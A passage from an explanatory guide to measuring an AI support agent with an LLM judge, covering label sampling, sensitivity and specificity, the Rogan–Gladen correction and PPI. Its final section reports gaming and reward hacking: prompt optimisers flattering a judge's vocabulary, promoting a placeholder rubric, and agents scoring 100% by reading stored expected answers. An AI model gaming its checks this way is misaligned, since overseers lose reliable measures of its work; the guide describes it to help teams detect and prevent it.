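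To know the specificity to within 5 points either way, the shop would need about 320 labelled breaches. At a failure rate of 30%, it would have to label over 1,000 random conversations to find them, which is more work than grading its whole set by hand. Lee and colleagues propose a method that needs less labelling, for teams that can influence the mix of labels. The team starts with a small pilot, for example ten passes and ten fails, and uses the judge's errors on those to decide how many more of each to collect.

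But the shop doesn't know which conversations are breaches until someone has labelled them. It could look for breaches in complaints, but those breaches may be unusually obvious, which would make the judge seem better at catching breaches than it is. It could also look among the conversations that the judge marked as failing.

### Sampling by the judge's verdict

Suppose the judge has graded 2,000 older conversations, passing 1,510 and failing 490. The shop has people label 100 from each group. They pass 88 of the 100 the judge passed and fail 86 of the 100 it failed.

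These figures show how often each of the judge's verdicts is right, which differs from sensitivity and specificity. Specificity, for example, is the share of breaches that the judge catches. If the shop treats the 200 as a random sample, it will count 12 + 86 = 98 breaches, of which the judge caught 86, and report a specificity of 88%. That is far too high, because the sample has too few of the conversations that the judge passed, and those contain every breach it missed.

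The shop can correct this by weighting. Each labelled conversation from the passed group stands for 1,510 / 100 = 15.1 conversations, and each one from the failed group stands for 4.9.

| | Labelled | Weight | Estimated number in the 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches the judge missed | 12 | 15.1 | 181 |
| Breaches the judge caught | 86 | 4.9 | 421 |

The specificity is then 421 / (421 + 181), or 70%. Weighting also raises the sensitivity from 86% to 95%. These match the results from the random sample because both examples use invented numbers for the same judge.

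This sample contains 98 breaches, compared with 60 in the random one, but its interval for specificity, 58% to 80%, is about as wide. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 12 missed breaches, each of which represents about 15 conversations. Labelling more of the conversations that the judge passed would narrow the interval.

A sample chosen by the judge's verdict can give the wrong idea of which way the judge errs. For *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A* (2026), researchers checked 15 items that a judge had accepted and 15 that it had rejected. People disagreed with seven of the rejections and two of the acceptances, and the researchers call the judge conservative. Whether it is conservative overall depends on how often it accepts. If it accepted 90% of items, about 12% of all items would be wrong acceptances and only 5% wrong rejections, so most of its mistakes would be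 lenient.

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, includes an example of weighting. Two judges graded 3,000 answers and disagreed on 252. Without seeing either verdict, one researcher labelled all 252, plus 252 on which the judges had agreed. The researcher agreed with the main judge, DeepSeek, on three in five of the disputed answers. After weighting, DeepSeek matched the human labels on 91.4% of answers. Without weighting, the figure would have been around 77%, because half of the labels came from the 8% of answers on which the judges disagreed. The refund shop could use this design to choose between its old judge and a new one, because only the conversations they grade differently can show which is more accurate.

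### When the reviewers disagree

Suppose the shop's two reviewers gave different labels to 5 of the 50 conversations they both labelled. They agreed on 90%, but with a sample this small, their underlying rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 97%. The judge can match at most one reviewer on each disputed conversation, so its average agreement with the two reviewers on those 50 can't exceed 95%.

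The judge's 87.5% therefore looks better if the reviewers agree with each other 90% of the time than if they agree 99% of the time. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, treats the consistency of its human reviewers as a limit on what agreement with a judge can show. Its main criterion is the "alt-test", a statistical test of whether a judge can replace one of the reviewers. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) takes a similar approach with 1,994 items, each labelled by three people. The average kappa between two people was 0.801, and the judges it classes as human-like include GPT-4.5, at 0.806, and Claude Sonnet 4, at 0.768.

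A judge can match human reviewers on kappa and still make different kinds of errors. A careful reviewer might fail a few good conversations but catch nearly every breach, while a judge with the same kappa passes nearly every good conversation but misses a few breaches. The shop should therefore also compare the sensitivity and specificity of the judge and the reviewers, measuring both against the manager's final decisions.

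The disputed labels also give some reason to doubt the rest. If the reviewers differ on 10% of the shared conversations, they would probably have differed on about 15 of the 150 that only one of them read, so some of the judge's 18 apparent misses may be human mistakes. Rereading only the 25 conversations on which the judge and the people disagree would make the judge look better, because every correction would turn a disagreement into an agreement. The shop should mix in some of the 175 on which they agree, without telling the reviewer which are which, and weight the results as before.

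### One agreed label, or the spread of opinion

Husain and Shankar think most small and medium-sized companies should let one expert, a "benevolent dictator", decide the labels. For a support agent, they suggest the director of customer service. A single expert avoids drawn-out conflicts and gives the team a consistent standard. The arithmetic above also requires one label per conversation, and Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a rule fixed beforehand.

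Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that a single label can discard information a team needs. Reviewers may disagree with each other, but one reviewer may also find two labels reasonable and have to pick one. Suppose the agent writes, "Your refund is lower because of our policy on opened items." A reviewer might think it defensible either to accept that as the reason for the smaller refund or to require a mention of the 10% fee.

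If a reviewer and a judge both rate a message as borderline but the instructions force a choice, the reviewer may pass it and the judge may fail it, so the labels record a disagreement. Another judge might appear more accurate because it also tends to pass borderline cases, even though it differs from the reviewer on which cases are borderline. Nobody can recover the original opinions from the forced labels, because many different combinations of opinions would produce the same labels.

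Guerdan and colleagues used 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models to compare two ways of choosing a judge: by its agreement with forced labels, or by its agreement with "response sets", in which a rater marks every answer that could reasonably apply. Judges chosen by forced labels performed up to 31% worse at jobs such as filtering content or estimating how common a problem was. The existing datasets held only forced human labels, so the researchers had to simulate how often a person who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. The gap grew as they raised this assumed rate.

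Their remedies take little work. The best is to state in the instructions how to treat a borderline case, or to add a "maybe" option with a clear rule for using it. If a team already has forced labels, it can ask reviewers to label about 100 items with both forced labels and response sets, then use those items to adjust the comparison. In the experiments, this worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item.

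The two positions overlap, because a benevolent dictator who writes down what counts as the customer's agreement is doing what Guerdan and colleagues recommend first. The shop should use one label for whether the customer agreed to the amount, since it sets the refund policy and can decide that "OK" followed by another question doesn't count. It has less authority over whether an explanation was clear, because customers differ in what they understand. For clarity, reviewers could have a "both reasonable" option, separate from "unknown", which is for gaps in the record. A result such as "80% clear, 12% borderline, 8% unclear" would be more useful to the shop than a pass rate that depends on how reviewers treated the borderline 12%.

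### RAND's comparison of judge designs

Once the shop has human labels, it can also use them to compare ways of building the judge. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, written for RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared five designs and five models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the mini version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The judges graded 235 student essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 biology answers and 70 transcripts of agents trying to order DNA. Human graders had already scored all of these, and those who scored the biology answers and agent transcripts were biologists with doctorates.

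The simplest design put the whole rubric in one prompt. The others split the rubric into smaller parts, had a model rewrite it, or used software to optimise the prompt on synthetic examples. The essays and harmful requests used one way of splitting the rubric, and the biology answers and agent transcripts used another. The table shows GPT-4.1's average distance from the human score, as a percentage of the scale.

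| Design | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | Agent transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one prompt | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| Rubric split into parts | 13.6 | 23.5 | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Prompt optimised on synthetic examples | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

The plain rubric was best or close to best everywhere. Dev and colleagues suspect that the optimised prompts had adapted to the synthetic examples, which may not have resembled the real ones. For harmful requests, the optimised prompt had almost five times the error of the original, and a team that checked it only on synthetic examples might never have noticed.

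The results also bear on whether the shop should make a separate call for each criterion. Splitting the biology rubric into individual items cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%, perhaps because small models struggle with many requirements at once. But splitting raised the error for all five models on the agent transcripts. The shop's results could differ, because those judges added up the items into one score, while the shop keeps its criteria separate, and the models are now old. Still, separate calls may not be better for long transcripts, so the shop can try both designs on its tuning labels and then measure the better one on the 200.

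RAND also ran a small pilot with non-experts. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays each, and three research assistants with at most introductory college biology graded all 48 biology answers. After allowing for differences between graders, GPT-4.1 with the plain rubric was closer to the experts than the non-experts were, by 3 percentage points on essays (statistically significant) and 1.5 points on biology (not significant). The researchers call the comparison preliminary because they calculated that samples of this size could reliably detect only differences of at least 3.5 points on essays and 8 points on biology.

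The difference in cost was clearer, at $300 for a person to grade 47 essays and about $0.19 for the judge. But this assumes that the expert grades already exist, and the refund shop will mostly be paying for the experts' time. If a judge can do about as well as people without the relevant knowledge, those people's labels are a weak standard for testing it. Husain and Shankar advise against outsourcing labelling for a similar reason, since outsiders lack unwritten knowledge of the product that a rubric can't fully capture.

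### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A team that already has reviewers can ask them to grade the conversations on which the judge is unsure. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, using Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model, to grade school science answers. The judge graded each answer ten times. If a large enough majority of the runs gave the same grade, that grade was kept, and otherwise the answer went to a person. The researchers raised the required majority from 55% to 95% and measured the judge's accuracy on the answers that did not go to a person.

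| Labels available | Required majority | Share the judge kept | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two (correct, incorrect) | Lowest | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| Two (correct, incorrect) | Highest | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Five | Lowest | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Five | Highest | 54.0% | 64.1% |

With five labels, the judge had to hand over almost half of the answers to gain about 5 points. Its agreement with people also started lower, at a kappa of 0.34 compared with 0.51 for two labels. This is another reason for the shop to use only pass and fail as verdicts.

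The two-label figures imply that the method picked sensible answers to send to people. Raising the threshold sent them another 12.6% of answers, and the judge had been right on only about half of those, about what guessing would achieve. But the judge still misgraded 19% of the answers it kept. Out of every 100 answers, the number misgraded and not sent to people fell only from about 22 to 16.

The refund shop could run its judge five times per conversation and send the conversation to a reviewer whenever the verdicts differ. Suppose they differ on 10 of the 200 test conversations, including 5 of the 18 breaches the judge had missed, and the reviewers label all 10 correctly. The specificity of the judge and reviewers together rises from 70% to 47/60, or 78%. They still miss the other 13 breaches because the judge passes them in all five runs. At the same rate, reviewers would need to check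 50 of the shop's 1,000 conversations, which would take about 17 hours at 20 minutes each.

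## Correcting the score for the judge's errors

Suppose the judge passes 750 of the shop's 1,000 conversations on whether the customer agreed to the amount before the refund call. The shop shouldn't report 75%, because some of those passes are breaches the judge missed. On the 200 labelled conversations, its sensitivity was 95% but its specificity was only 70%. The shop can't identify the missed breaches without reading the conversations, but it can estimate how many there are.

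### Two ways to get a pass

The judge passes a conversation either because the customer agreed and the judge recognised it, or because the customer didn't agree and the judge missed the breach. If θ is the share of conversations that people would pass, then

judge's pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

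For the shop, that is (0.75 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.65, or 69.2%. As a check, the judge would correctly pass about 658 of 692 good conversations and mistakenly pass about 92 of 308 breaches, for a total of 750 passes.

Lee and colleagues recommend this formula for judge models. Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

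The raw score can be wrong in either direction, depending on how good the agent is:

| True pass rate | Raw score from this judge |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 40% | 56% |
| 69% | 75% |
| 86% | 86% |
| 95% | 92% |
| 100% | 95% |

The judge's missed breaches and wrongful fails of good conversations cancel out when the true share of good conversations is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86%, for this judge. Below that rate, missed breaches outnumber wrongful fails and the raw score is too high, while above it the reverse is true and the score is too low. The raw score also understates progress, because a real improvement of 10 points raises it by only 6.5.

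The formula fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because such a judge passes good and bad conversations equally often and its score contains no information about the agent. The formula can also return impossible values. If this judge passed 28% of conversations, the corrected rate would be slightly negative, and Lee and colleagues would report it as 0.

### The interval around 69%

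The corrected rate depends on three estimates, and each adds uncertainty. Let p be the judge's pass rate on n conversations, q₁ its sensitivity on m₁ conversations that people passed, and q₀ its specificity on m₀ that people failed. Lee and colleagues give the variance as

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

For the shop, the three terms in the square brackets are about 0.00019, 0.00033 and 0.00016. Dividing their sum by 0.65² gives 0.0016, and 1.96 times the square root of that is 7.9 percentage points. The largest term comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 60 labelled breaches.

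With samples this small, Lee and colleagues adjust the counts before calculating the interval. They add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each group of labels, as in the earlier interval for specificity, and about two passes and two fails to the judge's count. The shop's specificity becomes 43/62, its sensitivity 134/142 and the judge's pass rate 74.9%. They also shift the interval's centre slightly, which gives a 95% interval of 61% to 77%, or about **69% plus or minus 8 points**.

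If the shop treated the judge as perfect, it would report 75% plus or minus 2.7 points. That interval starts at about 72%, so it excludes the corrected estimate. Grading more conversations would narrow the interval without moving it closer to the true value.

All these intervals describe the agent's pass rate on conversations like these, rather than the exact number of good conversations in this batch.

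### Using the same labels differently

The shop could also ignore the judge. People passed 140 of the 200 randomly chosen conversations, or 70% plus or minus 6.4 points. That interval is narrower than the corrected one, so in this case adding 1,000 judge verdicts through the Rogan–Gladen formula made the estimate less precise.

Another method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), takes the judge's average on the unlabelled conversations and adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts on the labelled ones. People passed 140 of the 200 labelled conversations and the judge passed 151, so the difference is −5.5 points and the estimate is 75 − 5.5 = **69.5%**.

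The variance of the corrected score is p(1 − p)/n, as before, plus the variance of the differences between the judge's and the human labels, divided by the number of human labels. Of the 200 conversations with human labels, the judge was too lenient on 18, too strict on 7 and right on the rest, so the variance of the differences is 25/200 − 0.055², or about 0.122. The total is 0.00019 + 0.122/200 = 0.0008, which gives an interval of plus or minus 5.5 points.

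Plain PPI relies on the judge's verdicts to the same extent whether the judge is good or bad. A refinement called PPI++ gives them a weight, λ, chosen to make the variance as small as possible:

estimate = human pass rate on the labelled set + λ × (judge's pass rate on the unlabelled set − judge's pass rate on the labelled set).

The best weight here is about 0.61, which gives an estimate of 0.70 + 0.61 × (0.750 − 0.755) = 69.7%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for pass/fail verdicts, this estimate matches a simpler calculation in large samples. People passed 133 of the 151 labelled conversations that the judge passed (88%) and 7 of the 49 that it failed (14%). Across the labelled and unlabelled sets, the judge passed 901 conversations and failed 299. Applying the two rates to these counts gives about 836 good conversations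 out of 1,200, again 69.7%.

The last column of this table shows the results if the judge caught 95% of breaches instead of 70%, with the same 200 labels and a true rate of 70%. The margins leave out the small-sample adjustment.

| Method | Estimate | Margin with this judge | Margin with a better judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 69.2% | ±7.9 | ±4.6 |
| Human labels alone | 70.0% | ±6.4 | ±6.4 |
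| PPI | 69.5% | ±5.5 | ±4.2 |
| PPI++ | 69.7% | ±4.9 | ±3.7 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction has the widest interval partly because it doesn't use all the information in the labels. In the random sample, 140 of 200 conversations deserved a pass, which is direct evidence of the agent's pass rate, but the formula uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It then divides by 0.65, which makes every sampling error about 50% larger.

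If the judge is accurate enough, Lee and colleagues' correction is more precise than human labels alone, but not more precise than PPI. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than the correction unless the judge is perfect. Lee and colleagues find that if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to be more precise than human labels alone, even with an unlimited number of judged conversations and a true pass rate of 50%, the most favourable case. At a true pass rate of 70% the threshold is about 87%, and with only 1,000 judged conversations and 200 labels it is about 90%.

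### Tests on simulated and real data

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity at 21 true pass rates from 0% to 100%. They repeated each simulation 10,000 times, with 1,000 judged items and 200 labelled ones each time. An interval that ignored judge error almost never contained the true rate, except near the point where the judge's mistakes cancel. Their corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time at every pass rate. Other combinations of sensitivity and specificity gave similar results.

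They also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers, to estimate how often each of six older models won. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and a random 10% of the votes served as labels. Over 100 random splits, the correction reduced the average error for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average.

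Correcting the scores didn't always improve the ranking of the six models:

| Judge | Share of votes used as labels | Correct ranking from raw scores | Correct ranking after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% of splits | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores already ranked the models well, and a correction based on few labels added more error from noise than it removed by reducing bias. Lee and colleagues mapped the error rates of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on Chatbot Arena. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat using human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

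Chen and colleagues compared the methods on newer Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. They used 10% of the votes, about 41 to 49 per pairing, as labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction gave 90% intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them nearly useless. The intervals were 35 to 44 points wide with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++.

Chen and colleagues didn't report intervals from the human labels alone, but the standard formula gives about 24 to 26 points for samples of that size, so even PPI++ seems to have gained nothing from these judges. The judges were weak, with sensitivity and specificity summing to between 1.14 and 1.46, and PPI++ also has to estimate its weight from the same few labels.

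Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case. When Mistral Large graded biology answers from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, its sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by that sum minus one, or 0.09, which magnifies errors elevenfold, and its intervals covered most of the range from 0% to 100%. PPI++ works better with a poor judge because it reduces the weight on the judge's scores towards zero, leaving an estimate based mainly on the human labels.

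### When the labels come from different conversations

Lee and colleagues know that PPI has lower variance, but they prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it **stays unbiased when the share of good conversations differs between the labelled set and the judged set**. Such differences are common because teams often label a set once and keep using it while the agent changes.

Suppose the shop labelled its 200 conversations last year, when the agent got the customer's agreement only half the time. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the judge would have passed 62.5% of them, 12.5 points too many. Today it passes 75%. Using last year's labels, the methods would give these estimates:

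- Rogan–Gladen correction: 69%
- PPI: 62.5%
- PPI++: 57%
- Human labels alone: 50%

Only the first correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula, is right. There are now fewer breaches for the judge to miss, so it makes fewer lenient mistakes, and last year's average difference between the judge and people no longer applies. The formula depends only on the chance that the judge misses any given breach, which hasn't changed. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where the true rate was 50% in the judged set and between 25% and 75% in the labelled set.

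The claim doesn't cover a change in the judge's error rates. If customers now write longer messages and the judge catches only 50% of breaches instead of 70%, a raw score of 75% corresponds to a true rate of 56%. The shop would still calculate 69% because it would be using the old specificity. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the length, style or type of conversation could cause such a change, as could a new version of the agent. They suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long replies, correcting each group's score and combining the results. That requires enough labelled passes and fails in every group.

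The choice of method therefore depends on where the labels come from. The refund shop drew its 200 labelled conversations at random from the same period and agent version as the 1,000, so it should use PPI++. A team with an older labelled set could use the Rogan–Gladen correction, but it should first label some recent conversations to check that the judge's error rates haven't changed.

Fiedler recommends naming the method and reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity with their intervals, so readers can see how much the result depends on the correction. The shop could write: "69.7% of conversations passed (95% interval 65% to 75%; PPI++ with 200 random human labels). The judge's raw score was 75%. Its sensitivity was 95% (91% to 98%) and its specificity 70% (58% to 81%)."

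### How many labels are needed

The value of a judge's verdicts depends on how well they predict the human ones. The usual measure is ρ², the square of the correlation between the two, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, and Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, give formulas that amount to the same thing:

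1 / effective labels = (1 − ρ²) / human labels + ρ² / all conversations.

"Effective labels" means the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge. This measure applies to PPI++ and similar methods, but not to the Rogan–Gladen correction.

The refund judge's ρ² is 0.48. With 200 labels and 1,200 conversations in total, the formula gives about 333 effective labels. By using the judge, the shop avoids labelling another 133 conversations, which would take about 44 hours at 20 minutes each. Judging an unlimited number of extra conversations would raise the number of effective labels only to about 385, because the first term depends on the human labels.

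In Kim's example, a team wants the precision of 200 human labels and has a judge with a ρ² of 0.7. With 2,000 conversations in total, the team needs 65 human labels. It would still need at least 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60 no matter how many more conversations the judge graded.

Arawjo ran simulations to find out when a judge is worth using alongside human labels. At a ρ² of 0.4 (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6 for pass/fail verdicts), adding the judge was equivalent to having roughly 1.5 times as many human labels. Below a ρ² of 0.2 (a kappa of about 0.43), the gain was too small to rely on, and Arawjo advises using the human labels alone. The refund judge, with a kappa of 0.69, is good enough to use.

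Scores need correcting even when the judge has high agreement. In Arawjo's simulated comparisons between equal groups, raw pass/fail scores from a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced a false difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

Arawjo also recommends at least 30 labels for each version or condition tested, and never fewer than 15. With so few labels, the judge may match every one by chance, and PPI will then treat it as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled items for each condition, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails. This keeps some uncertainty in the result without pushing the estimate in either direction.

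Thirty labels are too few for a precise pass rate, though. The next table shows roughly how many randomly chosen conversations the shop would need to label for a margin of 5 points, if the judge grades another 1,000.

| Method | Labels with this judge | Labels with a judge that catches 95% of breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1,130 | 150 |
| Human labels alone | 320 | 320 |
| PPI | 260 | 115 |
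| PPI++ | 190 | 90 |

With the current judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction would need more labels than there are conversations to grade. Most of those labels are needed because the judged set is limited in size. If the judge could grade an unlimited number of conversations, about 360 labels would be enough.

Lee and colleagues give a more encouraging example, in which they say about 200 labels, half of them passes, produce an interval less than 10 points wide. It assumes 90% sensitivity, 70% specificity, a raw score of 30% and unlimited judged items. The example is a poor guide for teams whose agents sometimes succeed, because a raw score of 30% from this judge corrects to exactly 0%, which cuts off the lower half of the interval. Even with that cut-off, their own formula gives a width of 13 points for 200 labels, and it takes about 360 to get below 10.

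### Which conversations to label

A team that can choose how many passes and fails to label can narrow the Rogan–Gladen interval. Lee and colleagues show that when sensitivity and specificity are both high, the best ratio of fails to passes is about

(1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)].

For the shop, this ratio is 0.33 × √6, or 0.82, which means about 90 fails and 110 passes instead of 60 and 140. The margin would shrink from 7.9 points to 7.5. But reviewers would have to read about 300 random conversations to find 90 fails, and the shop would do better to use all 300 labels.

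Kim also considers labelling more of the kinds of conversation on which the judge predicts people's labels poorly. If ρ² is 0.8 for one kind and 0.1 for another, this can reduce the number of labels needed by up to 13%. If the values are 0.6 and 0.3, the reduction is barely 2%. A plain random sample is nearly as good and easier to analyse, unless the shop finds that its judge does much worse on one kind of conversation, such as refunds with a restocking fee.

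### Direct auditing compared with a calibrated judge

If the shop must pay for human labels anyway, it could use all of them to measure the agent directly. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, published in October 2026, compares this direct auditing with using the labels to correct a judge's score. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions and then judged one another's answers, which made 56 pairs of judge and judged model. The correct answers were known, so the researchers could calculate each judge's error rates exactly. They then divided the number of labels that direct auditing needs by the number that the Rogan–Gladen correction needs for the same precision. A ratio above 1 means the judge saves labels.

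Only 6 of the 56 pairs had a ratio above 1 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult text questions, and none did on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. The highest ratio was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but its ratio was 0.25, so calibrating this judge would take four times as many labels as checking GPT-5.5 directly. GPT-5.5 answers about 81% of these questions correctly, so a judge can often agree with the answer key just by accepting most answers.

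These ratios are optimistic in that they assume unlimited free judging and an ideal mix of correct and incorrect answers in the labelled set, and ignore the work of finding that mix. With the price of the judge's calls included, each of the six successful pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than its break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. A 20-minute human review of a refund conversation would cost more than most of those prices, but the judge's calls also cost more for a long transcript than for a multiple-choice answer.

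In another way the comparison is too pessimistic, because it covers only the Rogan–Gladen correction. With that correction, the refund judge's ratio would be about 1.05, so the judge would seem hardly worth using. With PPI++ and unlimited judging, its ratio is 1.92. In large samples PPI++ can't do worse than human labels alone, so many of the 50 MMLU-Pro pairs that failed this test could still have saved some labels. It is unclear how many would have saved enough to justify the effort.

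The researchers also tested a way to improve direct auditing without a judge. They grouped GPT-5.5's answers by how confident the model said it was, then sampled randomly from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. The models were often overconfident, but this doesn't bias the result because the method uses confidence only to form the groups. Taking the same number of labels from every group raised the error to 4.6 points because most answers fell into one or two groups, which then got too few labels.

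Both approaches treat the human labels as correct. Suppose 70% of conversations deserve a pass, and reviewers wrongly fail 2% of the good ones and wrongly pass 10% of the breaches. They will pass 71.6% on average, and every method in this section will estimate that figure instead of 70%. More labels from the same reviewers won't remove the error, but rereading a mix of their labels, as suggested earlier, would help the shop estimate it.

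## What happens when an agent is optimised against the judge

The corrections in the last section depend on measurements of the judge's errors, and those measurements can stop being valid once the shop uses the judge's score to improve the agent. If the engineers keep whatever scores best, they keep real improvements but also changes that lead the judge to pass more bad conversations.

### Selecting for mistakes

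Suppose the engineers write 40 versions of the agent's instructions and have the judge score each one. A version's score is its true pass rate plus the judge's error on that version. Suppose the true pass rates have a standard deviation of 2 points across versions, the errors also have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the two are unrelated. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or 2.8 points, and the best of the 40 will on average score about 6 points above the mean. The share of that lead that is real is

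variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error) = 4 / (4 + 4) = 1/2.

The winner is therefore about 3 points better than the average version, and the judge overrates it by another 3. This can happen without any intent on the agent's part. Late in a project, when the easy improvements are already in place, the versions' true pass rates may have a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, and then only 6% of the winner's lead is real.

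Some of the judge's error depends by chance on which conversations it graded, and scoring the winning agent on new conversations removes that part. The rest comes from the judge's consistent biases and the faults it misses, which will raise the winner's score on new conversations too.

Tuning can also change the judge's error rates, and a correction based on old labels can't detect the change. Suppose the true pass rate stays at 70% after tuning, but the remaining breaches are ones the judge often misses, so its specificity falls from 70% to 40%. The judge now passes 84.5% of conversations. The Rogan–Gladen correction with the old specificity gives 83.8%, so the shop reports an improvement of about 14 points when the true pass rate hasn't changed. It can avoid this error only by labelling conversations from the tuned agent.

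### Prompt tuning in production

Software can also do the engineers' job, by rewriting a prompt over and over and keeping the version that scores best. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running such loops on ten sets of tests, nine of them for reviewing contracts and other legal documents and one for rating code. Several of the reported gains were false:

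- One optimiser adapted an agent's explanations to the vocabulary the judge preferred. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding faulty clauses.
- A software bug had reversed some human labels. An agent correctly reported missing tax clauses, the judge followed the wrong label and marked this as a mistake, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.
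- In a loop that tuned a judge of code quality, the optimiser replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the software silently recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. That was closer to the reference scores than the original judge's many 4s and 5s. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the software promoted the broken prompt.
- Agents scored 100% on 47 contract cases after finding the expected answers in saved files. Without access to the files, they scored 68.1%.

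Only the first of these came from the judge's preferences. A better judge wouldn't have prevented the other three, because an optimiser exploits any fault in the scoring process, including faults in labels and software.

Wahi's remedy is to let fixed checks in code overrule the language model that reviews each proposed change. The checks limit the number of edits and examples, reject instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the new prompt still produces output in the right format. The software then reruns the tests and reverses any change that lowers the pass rate. Some test cases are impossible to pass honestly, so a perfect score triggers an investigation.

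In about 50 rounds of tuning, these checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six were reversals of changes the reviewing model had approved, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi counts all 13 as bad changes prevented, which is generous. Two of them broke a limit on examples stricter than the one the optimiser had been given. Another was the placeholder prompt, which Wahi says elsewhere only a human audit caught.

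Wahi also keeps some test cases hidden from the optimiser. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 visible cases and 10.5 points on the 19 hidden ones. The similarity is encouraging, but the gain on the hidden cases amounts to only two cases. If the same judge grades both sets, the hidden cases also can't reveal a change that raises the judge's scores everywhere without improving the output. The explanations with the preferred vocabulary, for example, would probably have scored well on new contracts too.

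A second judge can test whether an agent has overfitted to the judge it was optimised against. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) tuned a research agent's prompt, then checked the tuned agent on new topics with a judge from another model family and a human review of 48 pairs. The gain persisted with the other judge, so prompt tuning can produce real improvements. According to the paper, its procedure detects overfitting but doesn't prevent it.

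The judge used to tune a prompt affects how well that prompt works with other judges. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) found that prompts tuned with a lenient judge worked better with a strict judge than prompts tuned with a strict judge did with a lenient one, and it recommended tuning with lenient judges. That could be risky for the refund shop, whose judge is already too lenient about breaches.

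Rewriting a judge's rubric may not be enough to protect it from gaming. Wahi revised the rubric for the code-quality judge over four rounds, and the judge's exact agreement with the reference scores never rose above the original 25 of 54 projects. Asking the judge to give its reasons before the score, without changing the rubric, raised agreement from 23 projects to 28. That gain is small and comes from a single run, and a model had produced 39 of the 54 reference scores. Judges can also be overfitted. The same prompt had matched 80% of the scores on the 15 projects used for tuning, but only 52% on all 54.

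### The judge's score as a training reward

Reinforcement learning applies the same selection to the model itself. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call gaming that arises this way reward hacking. The training studies below use GRPO, in which answer *i* with reward R*ᵢ* gets the "advantage"

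A*ᵢ* = (R*ᵢ* − average reward for the prompt) / standard deviation of those rewards.

Training reinforces answers with a positive advantage. It gives a mistaken pass the same weight as a deserved one.

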